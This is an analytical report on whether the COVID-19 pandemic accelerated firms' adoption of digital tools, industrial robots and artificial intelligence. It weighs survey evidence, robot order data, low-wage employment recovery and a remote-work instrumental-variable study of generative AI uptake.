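The Norwegian firms hit hardest by the crisis, as measured by temporary layoffs, also responded most strongly. In Germany, by contrast, exposure to the crisis made no visible difference. However, the Norwegian sample leaves out the very small firms that make up most of the German one.

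#### Why the results differ

Suppose that in 2020 an engineering company with 40 employees shelved a planned €200,000 system to coordinate its machines and spent €30,000 on laptops, Teams licences and an online ordering page. In the survey by Gathmann and colleagues, it would count as having invested because of the pandemic. In the Norwegian survey, it would count as both an adopter and a postponer. In the survey by Arntz and colleagues, the shelved system would be part of the missing investment, and the €30,000 would make up for little or none of it.

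All three descriptions are correct. The studies that found a push mostly counted firms that had made any change at all, and a great many had. Apart from the British 13%, which is only loosely comparable, they also have no normal-year figure to compare with their percentages. Arntz and colleagues estimated how much firms modernised and compared that with a counterfactual, which is a better test of acceleration. But their finding covers only advanced equipment in one country, so it doesn't settle whether firms' total use of digital technology, including laptops, rose above its earlier path. Use of communication tools probably did, since so much remote work has lasted, but there is little evidence for other technology.

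### Leading and lagging firms

Almost every study found that firms that were already ahead adopted the most digital technology. Across the 20 European countries, larger, more productive and more digital firms were more likely to introduce new technology in 2020 and 2021. In the World Bank surveys, 52% of large firms and 43% of small ones had increased their use of digital technology. Firms that were highly digital before the pandemic were around three times as likely as the least digital to increase their use and investment. Online sales were especially concentrated. In Vietnam, the top 5% of firms made more than 80% of them.

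These results show that the gap widened during the pandemic, but not that the pandemic was the cause. Large and productive firms also adopt new technology sooner in ordinary years, and productivity differences between firms in the same industry had been growing for decades, so the gap might have widened just as fast without COVID.

The best evidence that the pandemic itself affected firms' technology investment comes from Norway, where Barth and colleagues asked firms specifically about changes they had made because of it. They linked the answers to company accounts and found that more productive firms were more likely to have adopted new technology and slightly less likely to have postponed planned investments. The pandemic therefore changed technology plans in a way that favoured firms that were already more productive.

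The digital gap between countries may have narrowed. Over the World Bank's three survey rounds, the share of firms that had started or increased their digital use rose from 50% to 80% in Kenya and from 20% to 30% in the European countries. The IFC interprets this as poorer countries catching up, which may be right. But the figures count a Kenyan shop that starts taking orders on WhatsApp the same as a Polish factory that installs a new planning system, so they don't measure how much of the gap poorer countries closed.

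### Effects on productivity

Nobody has shown that the technology firms adopted in the pandemic made them much more productive. In the second CEP survey, over 40% of adopters said their workers' productivity had risen, but most reported no effect on turnover so far. More than 70% thought the technology had made them more resilient, which is plausible for firms that could not have operated without it. However, managers tend to judge their own purchases favourably, and a firm that used the technology to trade through a lockdown may gain nothing from it after its premises reopen.

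Later data from Norway are more informative because they do not depend on managers' opinions. *Creative disruption* (2026), the published version of the Norwegian study, reports that adopters were more likely to be taken over by another company in the short term. Adopters that stayed independent and in business were more likely to grow and to hire more scientists and engineers. Since adopters were already more productive, some of this growth would probably have happened anyway.

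The same problem affects comparisons between users and non-users of other advanced technologies. *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI* (Calvino, Costa and Haerle, 2026) studied firms in 15 OECD countries and found that skills and existing digital equipment explain part of adopters' productivity advantage, particularly for AI. A firm that buys the technology without skilled staff is likely to gain less.

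The investments that firms did not make could matter more for productivity than the ones they did. Arntz and colleagues suggest that the loss of frontier investment may help explain Germany's weak recovery. German output per hour grew by 0.47% a year between 2019 and 2023, compared with 1.77% in the United States. But Germany also suffered a much worse energy shock in 2022, and there is no matching survey to show whether American firms kept up their investment in frontier technology.

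## Robots and the automation of jobs

German manufacturers almost stopped buying advanced production technology during the pandemic, although several economists predicted in 2020 that firms would replace workers with machines because machines cannot fall ill. Robot sales boomed in 2021 and 2022, but North American orders were back at their pre-pandemic level by 2023. The low-paid American jobs that had looked most at risk had returned by early 2022.

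### Why a pandemic might favour machines

Robots cannot catch or spread the virus, so using them can reduce the risk that an outbreak will close a workplace such as a meatpacking plant. *"Forced Automation" by COVID-19?* (Ding and Saenz Molina, 2020) collected early examples of firms automating for this reason. Some hotels replaced desk clerks with check-in kiosks, and the Pennsylvania Turnpike went cashless and permanently laid off 500 toll collectors in June 2020. The turnpike had already planned to do this about a year and a half later, so the pandemic mainly changed the timing.

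Firms might also automate because they do not know whether their staff will be able to work next month. "Robots do not get sick", as Leduc and Liu (2020) put it in *Can Pandemic-Induced Job Uncertainty Stimulate Automation?* In their model, a firm with an unfilled job can install a robot or keep looking for a worker. It installs the robot if

cost of the robot < value of the automated job − value of the open vacancy

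Suppose an automated job is worth €100,000 to a firm and an open vacancy €60,000. The firm will pay up to €40,000 for a robot. If the risk of new lockdowns cuts the value of the vacancy to €45,000, the firm will pay up to €55,000. But uncertainty also makes households save more and spend less, which lowers the value of what the firm produces. If the automated job is then worth only €80,000, the limit drops to €35,000, and the firm is less likely to automate than it was at the start.

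Leduc and Liu fitted their model to American data from 1985 to 2018 and found that uncertainty raised automation, because the push towards robots was the stronger effect. A fall in workers' productivity alone lowered automation, because the resulting recession made robots not worth buying. The pandemic brought both shocks at once, so the model gives no clear prediction for 2020. The uncertainty would also have to last to raise automation. Leduc and Liu wrote in May 2020 about waves of infection that might keep returning without a vaccine, and the first vaccinations began that December.

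Earlier recessions gave another reason to expect automation. Since the 1980s, nearly all job losses in routine occupations, such as clerical and assembly work, have come during recessions, according to research by Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu. A firm in a slump has less production to interrupt when it automates, and not rehiring a worker is easier than dismissing one. The think tank EIG (2024) notes that each of the three American recessions before 2020 led to a "jobless recovery" lasting several years.

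From 2021 many employers had a different motive to automate, because they could not find enough staff. When firms automate to avoid infection or to cut costs in a slump, laid-off workers should find that their old jobs no longer exist. That test does not suit automation driven by a staff shortage, which can spread while almost everyone who wants a job has one.

### What the early studies measured

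Chernoff and Warman (2020), in *COVID-19 and Implications for Automation*, looked for occupations that combined a high risk of infection with tasks a machine could do. Women with low to middling pay and education were the most likely to hold such jobs, both in the United States and across 25 other countries. Şahin (2021), discussing the study, described its main premise as the idea that shocks can speed up existing economic trends. The study measured exposure to identify who would lose if that premise held, but it did not test whether firms were buying the machines.

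Ding and Saenz Molina, at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, used employment data to compare job losses in automatable occupations with those in other occupations. They counted an occupation as automatable if an earlier study, by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, had put its likelihood of automation at 70% or more. About 61 million American jobs met that standard in January 2020, including those of cashiers, waiters and receptionists. By April, 21.9% of these jobs had been lost, compared with 10.6% of other jobs. The gap narrowed from 11.3 percentage points in April to 4.2 in August, when it was equal to about 2.6 million jobs.

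Waiters lost their jobs because restaurants closed, regardless of whether their work could be automated. To allow for this, Ding and Saenz Molina compared occupations that were equally easy to do from home. Among jobs that people could not do at home, automatable ones were still 5.7 points further down in August than the others. Among jobs that people could do at home, automatable ones had done slightly better than the others. They interpreted the first result as a tentative sign of forced automation, though they acknowledged that they were "unable to observe actual automation". The second result does not fit that interpretation well, because software can replace a clerk who works at home as easily as one who works in an office. Workplace closures are a simpler explanation for both results.

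They based their warning on the Great Recession. Between 2007 and 2018, employment grew by 1% in automatable occupations and by 11% in others. They argued that the same could happen again if the COVID recession dragged on.

Only one of the early studies counted machines, and it used earlier epidemics. Saadi Sedik and Yoo (2021), in *Pandemics and Automation*, combined robot installations in 18 industries and 40 economies with the dates of SARS (2003), swine flu (2009), MERS (2012) and Ebola (2014). In simplified form, they estimated

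robots installed per 1,000 employees over the next *k* years = *β* × *epidemic* + controls

where *epidemic* is 1 if the WHO had declared one for that country and 0 if not. The estimate of *β* was about 0.35 extra robots after two years and 0.7 after four. In another version of the model, installations were about 20% higher after four years.

Swine flu accounts for 37 of the 57 national episodes, and it coincided with the worst of the financial crisis. Factories cut their robot purchases in 2009 and bought heavily afterwards, so what looks like an effect of the flu may be an ordinary recovery. Saadi Sedik and Yoo tried to rule this out by controlling for recessions and using the number of cases. When they dropped swine flu altogether, the estimate stayed about the same size but became much less precise. The remaining episodes are also weak evidence. The four countries in the sample with an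 Ebola episode, Spain, Britain, Italy and the United States, each had a handful of patients, which is unlikely to have changed what their car factories bought.

Later research on COVID has mostly returned to indirect measures of automation. Song, Beaulieu and colleagues (2023) found that American job advertisements between 2016 and 2021 fell more in occupations exposed to both disease and automation, such as food preparation and cleaning, but restaurant closures would also produce that pattern. *Gone with the crisis?*, by Dominguez, Parrado and Benítez, has a better design. It compares workers in Peru and the United States by automation risk, by whether lockdown rules restricted their industry, and over time. But it measures whether workers changed occupation or industry, which is still only indirect evidence of automation.

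### Robot installations since 2018

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, collects figures from nearly all the world's makers of industrial robots. It counts reprogrammable machines with at least three axes of movement, such as welding arms, and leaves out equipment built for a single purpose.

| Year | Industrial robots installed worldwide |
|---|---|
| 2018 | about 423,000 |
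| 2019 | about 390,000 |
| 2020 | about 390,000 |
| 2021 | about 526,000 |
| 2022 | about 553,000 |
| 2023 | 541,302 |
| 2024 | about 542,000 |
| 2025 | just over 600,000 |

Robot installations rose by about a third in 2021, then hardly changed for three years. IFR's *Global Automation in 2023 and beyond* links the small fall in 2023 to higher energy prices, higher interest rates and weaker orders for manufacturers. Installations grew again in 2025, and IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) forecasts 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

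Robot installations grew more slowly after the pandemic began than before it. They grew by about 5% a year from 2018 to 2025, after more than doubling in the previous five years. The increase since 2020 looks like a jump to a new level because 2019 and 2020 were both poor years.

The number of working robots more than doubled in seven years, to five million, but this does not by itself show acceleration, because the stock grows whenever factories install more robots than they scrap. If factories had kept installing 423,000 a year, they would have installed about 3.0 million between 2019 and 2025, compared with the about 3.5 million they actually installed.

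All of the growth in factory robot installations since 2018 came from China. Chinese factories installed about 154,000 robots in 2018 and 354,000 in 2025, when they accounted for 59% of the world total. In the rest of the world, installations fell from about 269,000 to about 247,000. South Korea has installed around 31,000 a year since 2019. In Germany, installations grew by 2% a year between 2020 and 2025, and in Japan they fell by 19% in 2025.

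China had also driven most of the increase in the 2010s, before the pandemic, according to Saadi Sedik and Yoo. COVID may have added to it because people stuck at home bought a lot of electronics and Chinese factories expanded to make them. Those factories would have bought robots to raise output, whereas the prediction was that firms would buy them to replace workers who might fall ill.

#### North American orders against a counterfactual

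North American companies ordered 39,708 robots in 2021, a record 44,196 in 2022 and 31,159 in 2023, according to *2023 North America Robot Orders Down 30% Over Record 2022* by the Association for Advancing Automation (A3), a trade group. Insurance Journal's *Robot Invasion Hit a Bump in 2023 as North American Economy Cooled* (2024) calls the 2023 drop the largest ever in the number of units.

Using the first nine months of each year extends the comparison to 2026. The simplest counterfactual is that orders would have stayed at their 2017 level.

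| First nine months of | Robots ordered in North America | Difference from 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 27,294 | |
| 2020 | 21,072 | −23% |
| 2021 | about 28,900 | +6% |
| 2022 | about 35,800 | +31% |
| 2023 | about 23,500 | −14% |
| 2025 | about 26,400 | −3% |
| 2026 | 28,984 | +6% |

The 2017 figure is from IFR, and the 2020 and 2021 figures are from Vision Systems Design's *Q3 Robot Orders Put 2021 on Track for Biggest Year Yet* (2021). The 2026 total is the sum of the 17,995 orders I-Connect007 reports for the first half and the 10,989 for the third quarter in O'Shei (2026), *Robot orders shift away from automotive assembly*. The other totals are annual figures minus fourth-quarter orders.

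Compared with 2017, the boom in robot orders was a temporary spike. Orders were almost a third higher in 2022 but well below the 2017 level a year later. However, 2017 is a demanding baseline because it was a record year. In the first nine months of 2019, North American companies ordered only about 24,000 robots. The boom was larger relative to 2019, but orders were still back at that year's level in 2023.

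The 2026 figure is about a fifth higher than the 2019 figure, but the true increase is probably smaller. A3's total for 2025 was 36,766, 17% more than its 2024 total of roughly 31,300. Yet RoboticsTomorrow's *Robot Orders Grow 6.6% in 2025* (2026) reports growth of only 6.6%, because it compares the same companies in both years. Most of the difference presumably comes from companies that had just started reporting. Without them, orders in 2026 would be about 10% higher than in 2019, which is slow growth for seven years.

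Industrial robots are also a poor measure of automation in the jobs that the 2020 prediction was mostly about. According to Saadi Sedik and Yoo, the American car industry had 116 robots per 1,000 employees in 2014, while food manufacturing had about five. Hotels and restaurants use very few. Professional service robots, which carry goods around warehouses or clean floors, are closer to those jobs, and IFR (2026) reports that shipments rose by 24% in 2025 to almost 250,000. Nearly half of these were for transport and logistics, however, and the increase came years after the lockdowns. Neither count includes check-in kiosks, self-service checkouts or software.

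### The return of low-paid work

In the United States, employment among low-paid workers recovered after the pandemic, and their pay grew faster than that of other workers. If machines had replaced these workers on a large scale, more of them would have competed for fewer jobs, their employment would have stayed down, and their pay would have lagged.

Autor, Dube and McGrew (2023), in *The Unexpected Compression*, ranked occupations by average pay and divided them into thirds. Between January and May 2020, employment fell by more than 18% in the lowest-paid third, 8% in the middle and 4% at the top. By early 2022, all three had essentially returned to their old levels. Low-paid employment took far longer to recover after the financial crisis.

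Pay rose fastest for the lowest-paid American workers. Between January 2020 and June 2023, the hourly wage at the 10th percentile, below which a tenth of workers earn, grew by 8.1% after inflation. The median rose by about 1%, and the wage at the 90th percentile fell by 1.5%. In the latest version of their paper, Autor and colleagues estimate that this narrowing reversed around a third of the rise in wage inequality over the previous four decades.

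Autor and colleagues conclude that low wages rose because employers had to compete for staff. The gains went mainly to young workers without a degree who changed employers, and wages at the bottom rose more where unemployment was lower and more people were switching jobs. Minimum-wage laws do not explain the rise, because low wages also jumped in states that had only the federal minimum. The researchers suspect that American policy helped, because the government gave laid-off workers generous benefits instead of paying employers to keep them, which left people freer to look for better jobs.

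In 2020, David Autor and Elisabeth Reynolds, who introduced the term "forced automation", predicted the opposite, with too few low-wage jobs and stagnating pay. The later paper cites that forecast to explain why its title calls the result unexpected.

Low wages have kept most of their gain relative to middle and high wages. Dube's *The Wage Compression that Persisted* finds that this relative gain was still large in November 2025, although low wages had barely grown after inflation that year. A weaker labour market could erode the gain.

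These averages are consistent with automation in particular jobs. Low-paid employment as a whole can recover while one occupation within it disappears, and the Pennsylvania toll collectors did not get their jobs back. The totals also cannot show how many people employers would have hired if no machines had been available. But they do rule out replacement on the scale that Ding and Saenz Molina feared, in which millions of jobs lost in the spring of 2020 never came back.

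### Automation because of a labour shortage

Rising pay for low-wage workers can give employers a reason to automate. Suppose an ordering kiosk costs a restaurant $6,000 a year and saves 500 hours of work. If workers earn $11 an hour, the kiosk saves only $5,500 and isn't worth having, but at $13 it saves $6,500 and is. If the restaurant is also short of a cook, the owner can move the cashier to the kitchen, and nobody loses a job. Employment and wages would look just as they did in 2022, so the American recovery is not evidence against this kind of automation.

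The robot boom at first fits a shortage of workers, since orders peaked in 2022, when employers were struggling to hire. The fit is weaker after that because, as EIG shows, American unemployment stayed at 4% or lower for more than two years up to the spring of 2024, yet robot orders fell by 30% in the middle of that period. In Robotics & Automation News (2024), A3's president, Jeff Burnstein, blamed the drop on the slow economy, higher interest rates and companies having bought too many robots in 2022. If he is right that companies overbought, part of the boom consisted of orders that would otherwise have come a year or two later.

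Few studies have directly measured what firms installed after 2020. The best is still the German survey, but it ended too early to include any machines that employers bought later because they could not fill jobs.

A3 cites labour shortages, the return of production from abroad and the wish to raise productivity as reasons for the rise in orders in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, orders rose by 90% from makers of car parts and by 98% from electronics and semiconductor firms, but by only 7.5% from car manufacturers. Labour shortages may partly explain the larger increases, but industries that nearly doubled their orders in a year are probably also building new factories.

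## The adoption of artificial intelligence

Firms' use of AI hardly grew in 2020 and 2021 and rose sharply only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. This timing suggests that the pandemic did not directly drive AI adoption. But the pandemic could have had a delayed effect, if firms that moved their work online in 2020 found it easier to adopt AI once the technology improved. The most detailed study of that question, on remote hiring in the United States, found such an effect but probably overstates it. The main cause was almost certainly better AI models, which resulted from research that began before 2020.

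### When AI use took off

No survey of firms has used the same question about AI every year since 2018. The longest series comes from McKinsey, which has changed its definition of an AI user twice. According to *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a company counted as a user in 2018 and 2019 if it had built an AI capability into a process or product. From 2020 it had to have adopted AI in at least one business function, such as marketing, and since 2025 it has had to use AI regularly in at least one function.

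The Census Bureau's figures for American firms are even harder to combine into a single series. The 3.2% for 2016 to 2018 comes from a yearly survey. Since 2023 the Bureau has also asked about AI in a survey of business conditions that it runs every two weeks. At first it asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, but in November 2025 it widened the question to cover AI use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). Eurostat has comparable figures from 2021 onwards for firms in the European Union with at least ten employees.

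Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, avoided changes of definition by using the same measure for every year from 2016 to 2025. A language model read the passages about AI in the annual reports of 510 large American companies and scored each company from 1 (no sign of use) to 5 (AI at the core of the business). The last column of the table shows the share of companies that scored 4 or 5, meaning that they at least used AI in production and expected a return from it.

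| Year | Respondents to McKinsey whose organisation used AI | US firms | EU firms | S&P 500 companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 47% | 3.2% | | |
| 2019 | 58% | | | |
| 2020 | 50% (new definition) | | | |
| 2021 | 56% | | 8% | 4.5% |
| 2022 | 50% | | | 4.9% |
| 2023 | 55% | 3.7% | 8% | 10.2% |
| 2024 | 72%, later 78% | 6.0% | 13.5% | 15.4% |
| 2025 | 88% (new definition) | 10.0% | 20% | 21.4% |
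| 2026 | 89% | about 20% (new question) | | |

None of these series turns sharply upward in 2020. McKinsey's figure fell that year, but the definition changed at the same time, so the fall means little. Under the definition used from 2020 to 2024, the share rose by five percentage points in the three years to 2023 and by 17 points the next year. Adoption among European firms did not increase between 2021 and 2023. Among American firms, it rose by half a point in the five years to October 2023 and by more than six points in the next two years, although the first comparison joins two different surveys.

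The American figure then doubled within months, mostly because the survey question changed. *From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) cites research in which 7% of American firms reported using AI to produce goods or services, while 17% reported using it in any business function. Comparing the 3.7% of 2023 with the 20% of 2026 therefore greatly exaggerates the growth. On the old question alone, use still rose by more than two and a half times in two years.

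Annual reports have a different weakness, since they show what a company thinks is worth telling investors. Netflix gets the lowest score in all ten years, even though it has long used machine learning to recommend films. Companies also had more reason to mention AI after ChatGPT made it fashionable, so some of the rise among S&P 500 companies may reflect more writing about AI rather than more use of it. However, the surveys, which do not depend on annual reports, show a rise at a similar time.

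### What happened in 2020

In its 2020 survey of 2,395 people, McKinsey asked how the pandemic had affected their companies' investment in AI. The AI Index (2021), a yearly report from Stanford University, reproduces the answers. Half of the respondents said the pandemic had had no effect, 27% said their company had increased its investment, and less than a quarter said their company had cut it. Increases were most common in health care, pharmaceuticals and the car industry.

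The companies that invested more only slightly outnumbered those that invested less. The answers do not show the amounts, so a few large increases could have outweighed many small cuts. The AI Index concluded that the pandemic had slowed adoption. Its US hiring data also suggest a slowdown, since advertisements for AI jobs fell by 8.2% in 2020, to about 301,000.

Private investment in AI companies rose by 9.3% in 2020, compared with 5.7% the year before, although fewer new companies received funding. Drug discovery attracted $13.8 billion, more than four times as much as in 2019. That increase was larger than the rise in total investment, so investment in all other fields combined must have fallen, and part of the apparent pandemic boom in AI was money redirected from them.

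#### AI tools for diagnosing COVID-19

Hospitals had the most obvious reason to adopt AI in 2020. They were short of tests and staff, and software that could detect COVID-19 on a chest scan would have helped with both. Researchers produced hundreds of such tools within months, but very few were fit to use.

*Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, a review by Laure Wynants and colleagues, first appeared in the medical journal BMJ in 2020 and was updated as new research came out. By early 2021 it covered 232 models, some based on machine learning and others on simpler statistics. Almost all had a high risk of bias, so their reported accuracy was probably too high. The reviewers considered two promising enough to test in more hospitals. Both used ordinary patient data, such as age and symptoms, instead of scans.

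Michael Roberts, Derek Driggs and colleagues (2021), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19*, reviewed only studies that applied machine learning to chest X-rays and CT scans. Of the 2,212 studies they found, 62 were sound enough to review in detail, and they judged that none of these had produced a tool of potential clinical use. One common mistake was to take the examples of patients without COVID from a collection of scans of children aged one to five, while the COVID patients were adults. Software trained on those scans can get nearly every answer right by telling children from adults, even if it cannot detect COVID.

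These reviews cover published research, so they do not rule out that some hospitals bought a commercial tool that worked. But they show that urgent demand was not enough to produce tools that worked. The researchers had the motive and the computing power but lacked good data, which takes time to collect.

### Whether remote work prepared firms for AI

The pandemic may have helped firms adopt AI later by making them build digital systems and hire people who turned out to be useful for AI. Schubert (2026), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, tested this with nearly all online job advertisements in the United States. For each of the 87,032 firms in the main sample, Schubert calculated the share of advertisements that offered remote or hybrid work in 2021 and the first nine months of 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The outcome is the share of advertisements that mentioned generative AI,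 as a skill or as part of the job, between October 2023 and September 2024.

A simple comparison of these two shares would be misleading. Generative AI tends to be useful in jobs that people can do at home, such as writing manuals, and a manager who likes new technology may be quick to adopt both remote work and AI. Either could explain why the two appear in the same firms without one causing the other.

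#### How the instrument works

Schubert's solution was to look for differences in remote hiring that had nothing to do with a firm's own taste for technology. Economists call a source of such differences an instrument. Here it is the pressure to offer remote work that comes from other employers:

pressure = share of local jobs that people could do at home × share of the firm's own jobs that people could do at home

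Two insurance companies with the same mix of jobs might recruit in different cities. In 2019, people could have done 61% of advertised jobs at home in the first company's city and 41% in the second's, which is about the gap between high-pressure and low-pressure firms in the data. In 2021, the first insurer would lose applicants to neighbouring employers unless it also offered remote work, while the second could more easily require staff to work in the office. If the first insurer later advertised for more people with AI skills, remote work would be a possible reason, because the two companies were alike to begin with.

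The calculation has two steps. Schubert first predicted each firm's remote hiring from this pressure, then measured whether firms with higher predicted remote hiring mentioned generative AI more often:

generative AI share = *α* + *β* × *predicted remote share* + controls

The controls include industry, education requirements, and the firm's remote hiring and demand for technology skills in 2019. They also include each half of the pressure formula separately, so a city that is better for AI, or a firm whose jobs are better suited to it, should not distort the result.

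A second version compares occupations within the same firm, such as an insurer's claims handlers and receptionists. Executives' general enthusiasm for technology cannot explain differences between the two groups, because it affects both.

| Effect of 10 points more remote hiring on the share of advertisements that mention generative AI | Simple comparison | With the instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Across firms | 0.035 points | 0.41 points |
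| Across occupations within a firm | 0.005 points | 0.71 points |

#### Why remote work might help

Schubert calls the proposed mechanism a technology ladder, because what a firm builds for one technology makes the next one cheaper. For example, a firm might need €100,000 worth of data systems and skills to introduce generative AI. It already owns €30,000 worth of older systems, and it added another €20,000 worth when it moved to remote work. If it can reuse half of what it owns, generative AI will cost it €75,000, compared with €85,000 if it had not moved to remote work.

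Remote work can also reduce the gain from AI. People who skip the commute put some of the saved time into their work, and a firm loses that benefit when it automates their tasks. On the other hand, remote teams are harder to coordinate, so automating some of their work removes part of the problem. In Schubert's model, going remote makes a firm keener on generative AI if

cost saved by reuse + coordination losses avoided > time savings lost

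The job advertisements support the claim about reuse. Firms under more pressure to move to remote work began seeking more computer specialists, managers and people with data skills. Firms that had hired for such skills before the pandemic were also more likely to adopt generative AI when their jobs suited it.

Schubert also used a language model to sort what companies told investors in earnings calls. Of the calls that mentioned investments for remote work, more than a quarter mentioned data infrastructure and 16% mentioned cloud and remote access. When companies reported adopting generative AI, they credited their existing data infrastructure in 44% of calls and their existing cloud systems in 29%. But they may have built those systems before the pandemic. The factor they credited most often, earlier experience with machine learning and analytics (47%), has little to do with remote work.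 The German survey also fits the mechanism poorly, since the pandemic prompted almost no purchases of data-analysis software by firms there.

The effect was about two and a half times as large in companies that later ordered staff back to the office. Schubert suggests that these companies coped badly with remote work and turned to AI as a remedy. That is possible, but they make up less than 1% of the sample and come from a database of mostly large, listed companies, so their size could also explain the larger effect.

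#### Testing the assumption

The instrument is valid only if pressure from other employers affected a firm's use of generative AI solely through remote work. This assumption is demanding because cities with many jobs that people can do at home also have many programmers and consultants, so an office-based firm there may find AI skills more easily than a similar firm elsewhere. The controls account for local advantages that all firms share equally, but not for those that are greatest for office-based firms, as one would expect with a technology that is mainly useful for office work.

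Schubert ran several checks:

| Check | Across firms, per 10 points of remote hiring | Within firms, per 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Without technology firms | 0.21 | 0.73 |
| Commuting times instead of other employers' jobs | 0.46 | 1.08 |

Leaving out technology firms halves the effect across firms but barely changes the effect within firms. Much of the effect across firms therefore comes from an industry that sells AI as well as using it. In a comparison of branches of the same firm in different cities, dropping San Francisco, San Jose and Seattle lowers the estimate from 0.83 to 0.53 points, which is still clearly above zero.

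The commuting instrument uses the average commute instead of pressure from other employers, on the theory that workers value remote jobs more where commutes are long. It gives similar or larger results. But big cities have both long commutes and many technology workers, so the two instruments could share the same flaw.

Schubert also checked whether the instrument predicted changes in hiring from 2017 to 2019, before remote work could have had any effect. Across firms, the check found no sign that high-pressure firms had already been turning to AI. Within firms, the check is uninformative because the instrument no longer predicts remote hiring in the smaller sample available for those years. Even the check across firms could not detect any advantage that office-based firms in office-heavy cities had specifically in generative AI, because it would have appeared only after ChatGPT.

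Another reason for caution is that the estimated effect is nearly 12 times as large with the instrument as without it across firms, and more than 100 times as large within them. Schubert's explanation is that firms that chose remote work freely were less inclined to adopt generative AI. Errors in the data could also make the simple estimate too small, since job advertisements are only a rough guide to where people work. But an instrument that slightly violates its central assumption can produce estimates that are far too large.

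#### How much of the rise this explains

The average firm mentioned generative AI in only 0.09% of its job advertisements in 2023–24, and more than 96% of firms never mentioned it. Almost no firms advertised for these skills before ChatGPT, so the average share rose by roughly 0.09 percentage points.

Remote hiring at the average firm grew from 1.3% of advertisements in 2019 to 6.0% in 2021–22. If each extra point raised mentions of generative AI by 0.041 points, as the main estimate implies, the increase of 4.7 points would have produced

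4.7 × 0.041 = 0.19 points

This is twice the actual rise. It implies that without the growth in remote hiring, mentions of generative AI would have been below zero, so the estimate cannot hold for the average firm. It may still be right for the smaller group of firms that changed their behaviour in response to the instrument, since an instrument measures the effect only on those firms. The simple comparison gives 0.016 points, or nearly a fifth of the rise, but it has the flaws that the instrument was meant to correct.

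The study is reasonable evidence that remote work helped some firms move towards generative AI, but it does not show how much of the overall increase came from the pandemic. Much of the early use began when employees started using a chatbot without any change in their job description, which job advertisements do not record.

#### Hybrid workers use AI most

In a survey by Barrero and colleagues, hybrid workers were the most likely to use generative AI for their jobs, and people who worked entirely on site were the least likely.

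Earnings follow the same pattern, which suggests that the type of job may be a simpler explanation than remote work. Hybrid workers are often well-paid professionals who spend the day on reports, emails and spreadsheets, which AI is good at. Nurses and bricklayers have fewer uses for AI and cannot work from home. If working from home caused people to use AI, one would also expect fully remote workers to use it most. The survey did not randomly assign people to work at home or elsewhere, so it cannot separate the effect of location from the effect of the job.

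### Better models

The research behind ChatGPT was well advanced before the pandemic.

| Date | Technical step |
|---|---|
| June 2017 | Google researchers publish the transformer, the design behind modern language models |
| June 2017 | Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind train software on people's choices between pairs of results, a method later used for ChatGPT |
| June 2018 | OpenAI releases its first GPT model |
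| October 2018 | Google publishes BERT, a model for interpreting text |
| February 2019 | OpenAI announces GPT-2 |
| January 2020 | OpenAI researchers show that language models improve predictably with size, data and computing power |
| May 2020 | OpenAI publishes GPT-3, more than 100 times as large as GPT-2 |
| January 2022 | OpenAI presents InstructGPT, which people's ratings have trained to follow instructions |
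| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |

The first six steps came before the WHO declared a global emergency or in the same month. GPT-3 appeared two months after most lockdowns began, too soon for the pandemic to have inspired it. The later steps came during the pandemic years, but they extended existing methods.

GPT-3 also helps test whether the pandemic created demand for AI. OpenAI opened it to selected businesses in June 2020 and dropped the waiting list in November 2021. Firms could have used a capable language model while their staff were at home and their need for digital help was greatest. Few did, and adoption figures stayed flat. ChatGPT was better at following instructions, free to try, and usable by people who could not program. Within about a year of its release, adoption rose in both the United States and Europe, even though they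 had handled the pandemic differently. McKinsey's *AI at work but not at scale* likewise attributes the spread of AI in companies largely to generative AI.

The pandemic may have slightly sped up AI research. According to the AI Index, attendance at nine large AI conferences almost doubled in 2020, when most of them moved online, and the number of journal articles on AI grew by 34.5%, compared with 19.6% the year before. But watching a conference from home is cheaper than flying to it, so higher attendance is weak evidence of faster progress. Many of the articles must also have reported work from 2019.

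#### Cloud and data-centre spending

Data centres are a more plausible link between the pandemic and AI. Video calls, online shopping and remote access to files raised demand for cloud computing, and the companies that supplied it later supplied the computing power for AI. Microsoft is the best example because it hosted OpenAI's models.

Microsoft's annual reports show its spending on property and equipment, much of which goes on data centres:

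| Year to June | Spending on property and equipment | Average growth a year since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $8.3 billion | |
| 2019 | $13.9 billion | 19% |
| 2022 | $23.9 billion | 20% |
| 2024 | $44.5 billion | 36% |

Spending grew almost as fast in the three years before the pandemic as in the three years that included it. The main acceleration came after the release of ChatGPT. Yu and colleagues found the same timing more widely. Investment by Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta rose to a higher level relative to revenue in 2023, and went mainly into data centres, networks and specialised AI chips.

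Amazon invested much more during the pandemic, but a large part of that money paid for warehouses and delivery. Ordinary cloud servers are also a poor substitute for AI chips. The pandemic probably left the cloud companies with more cash and more customers, which made the later boom easier to finance. But Microsoft had already invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, so its interest in AI did not start with COVID.

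### Adoption in late 2026

About a fifth of American firms now use AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share at 17% to 20% between December 2025 and early May 2026. TechInformed, citing government research, reports just over 21% for the second quarter.

Most firms are small, so the share of firms that use AI understates how many people work for a company that uses it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, reports that the 18% of firms using AI between November 2025 and January 2026 employed 32% of workers. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* shows that by August 2026 the share of firms using AI ranged from about a fifth of the smallest to more than a third of the largest.

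Employees are ahead of their employers in adopting AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports a survey in which about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025. Many may use a chatbot on their own initiative, and a manager who answers a survey for the whole firm may not know about it.

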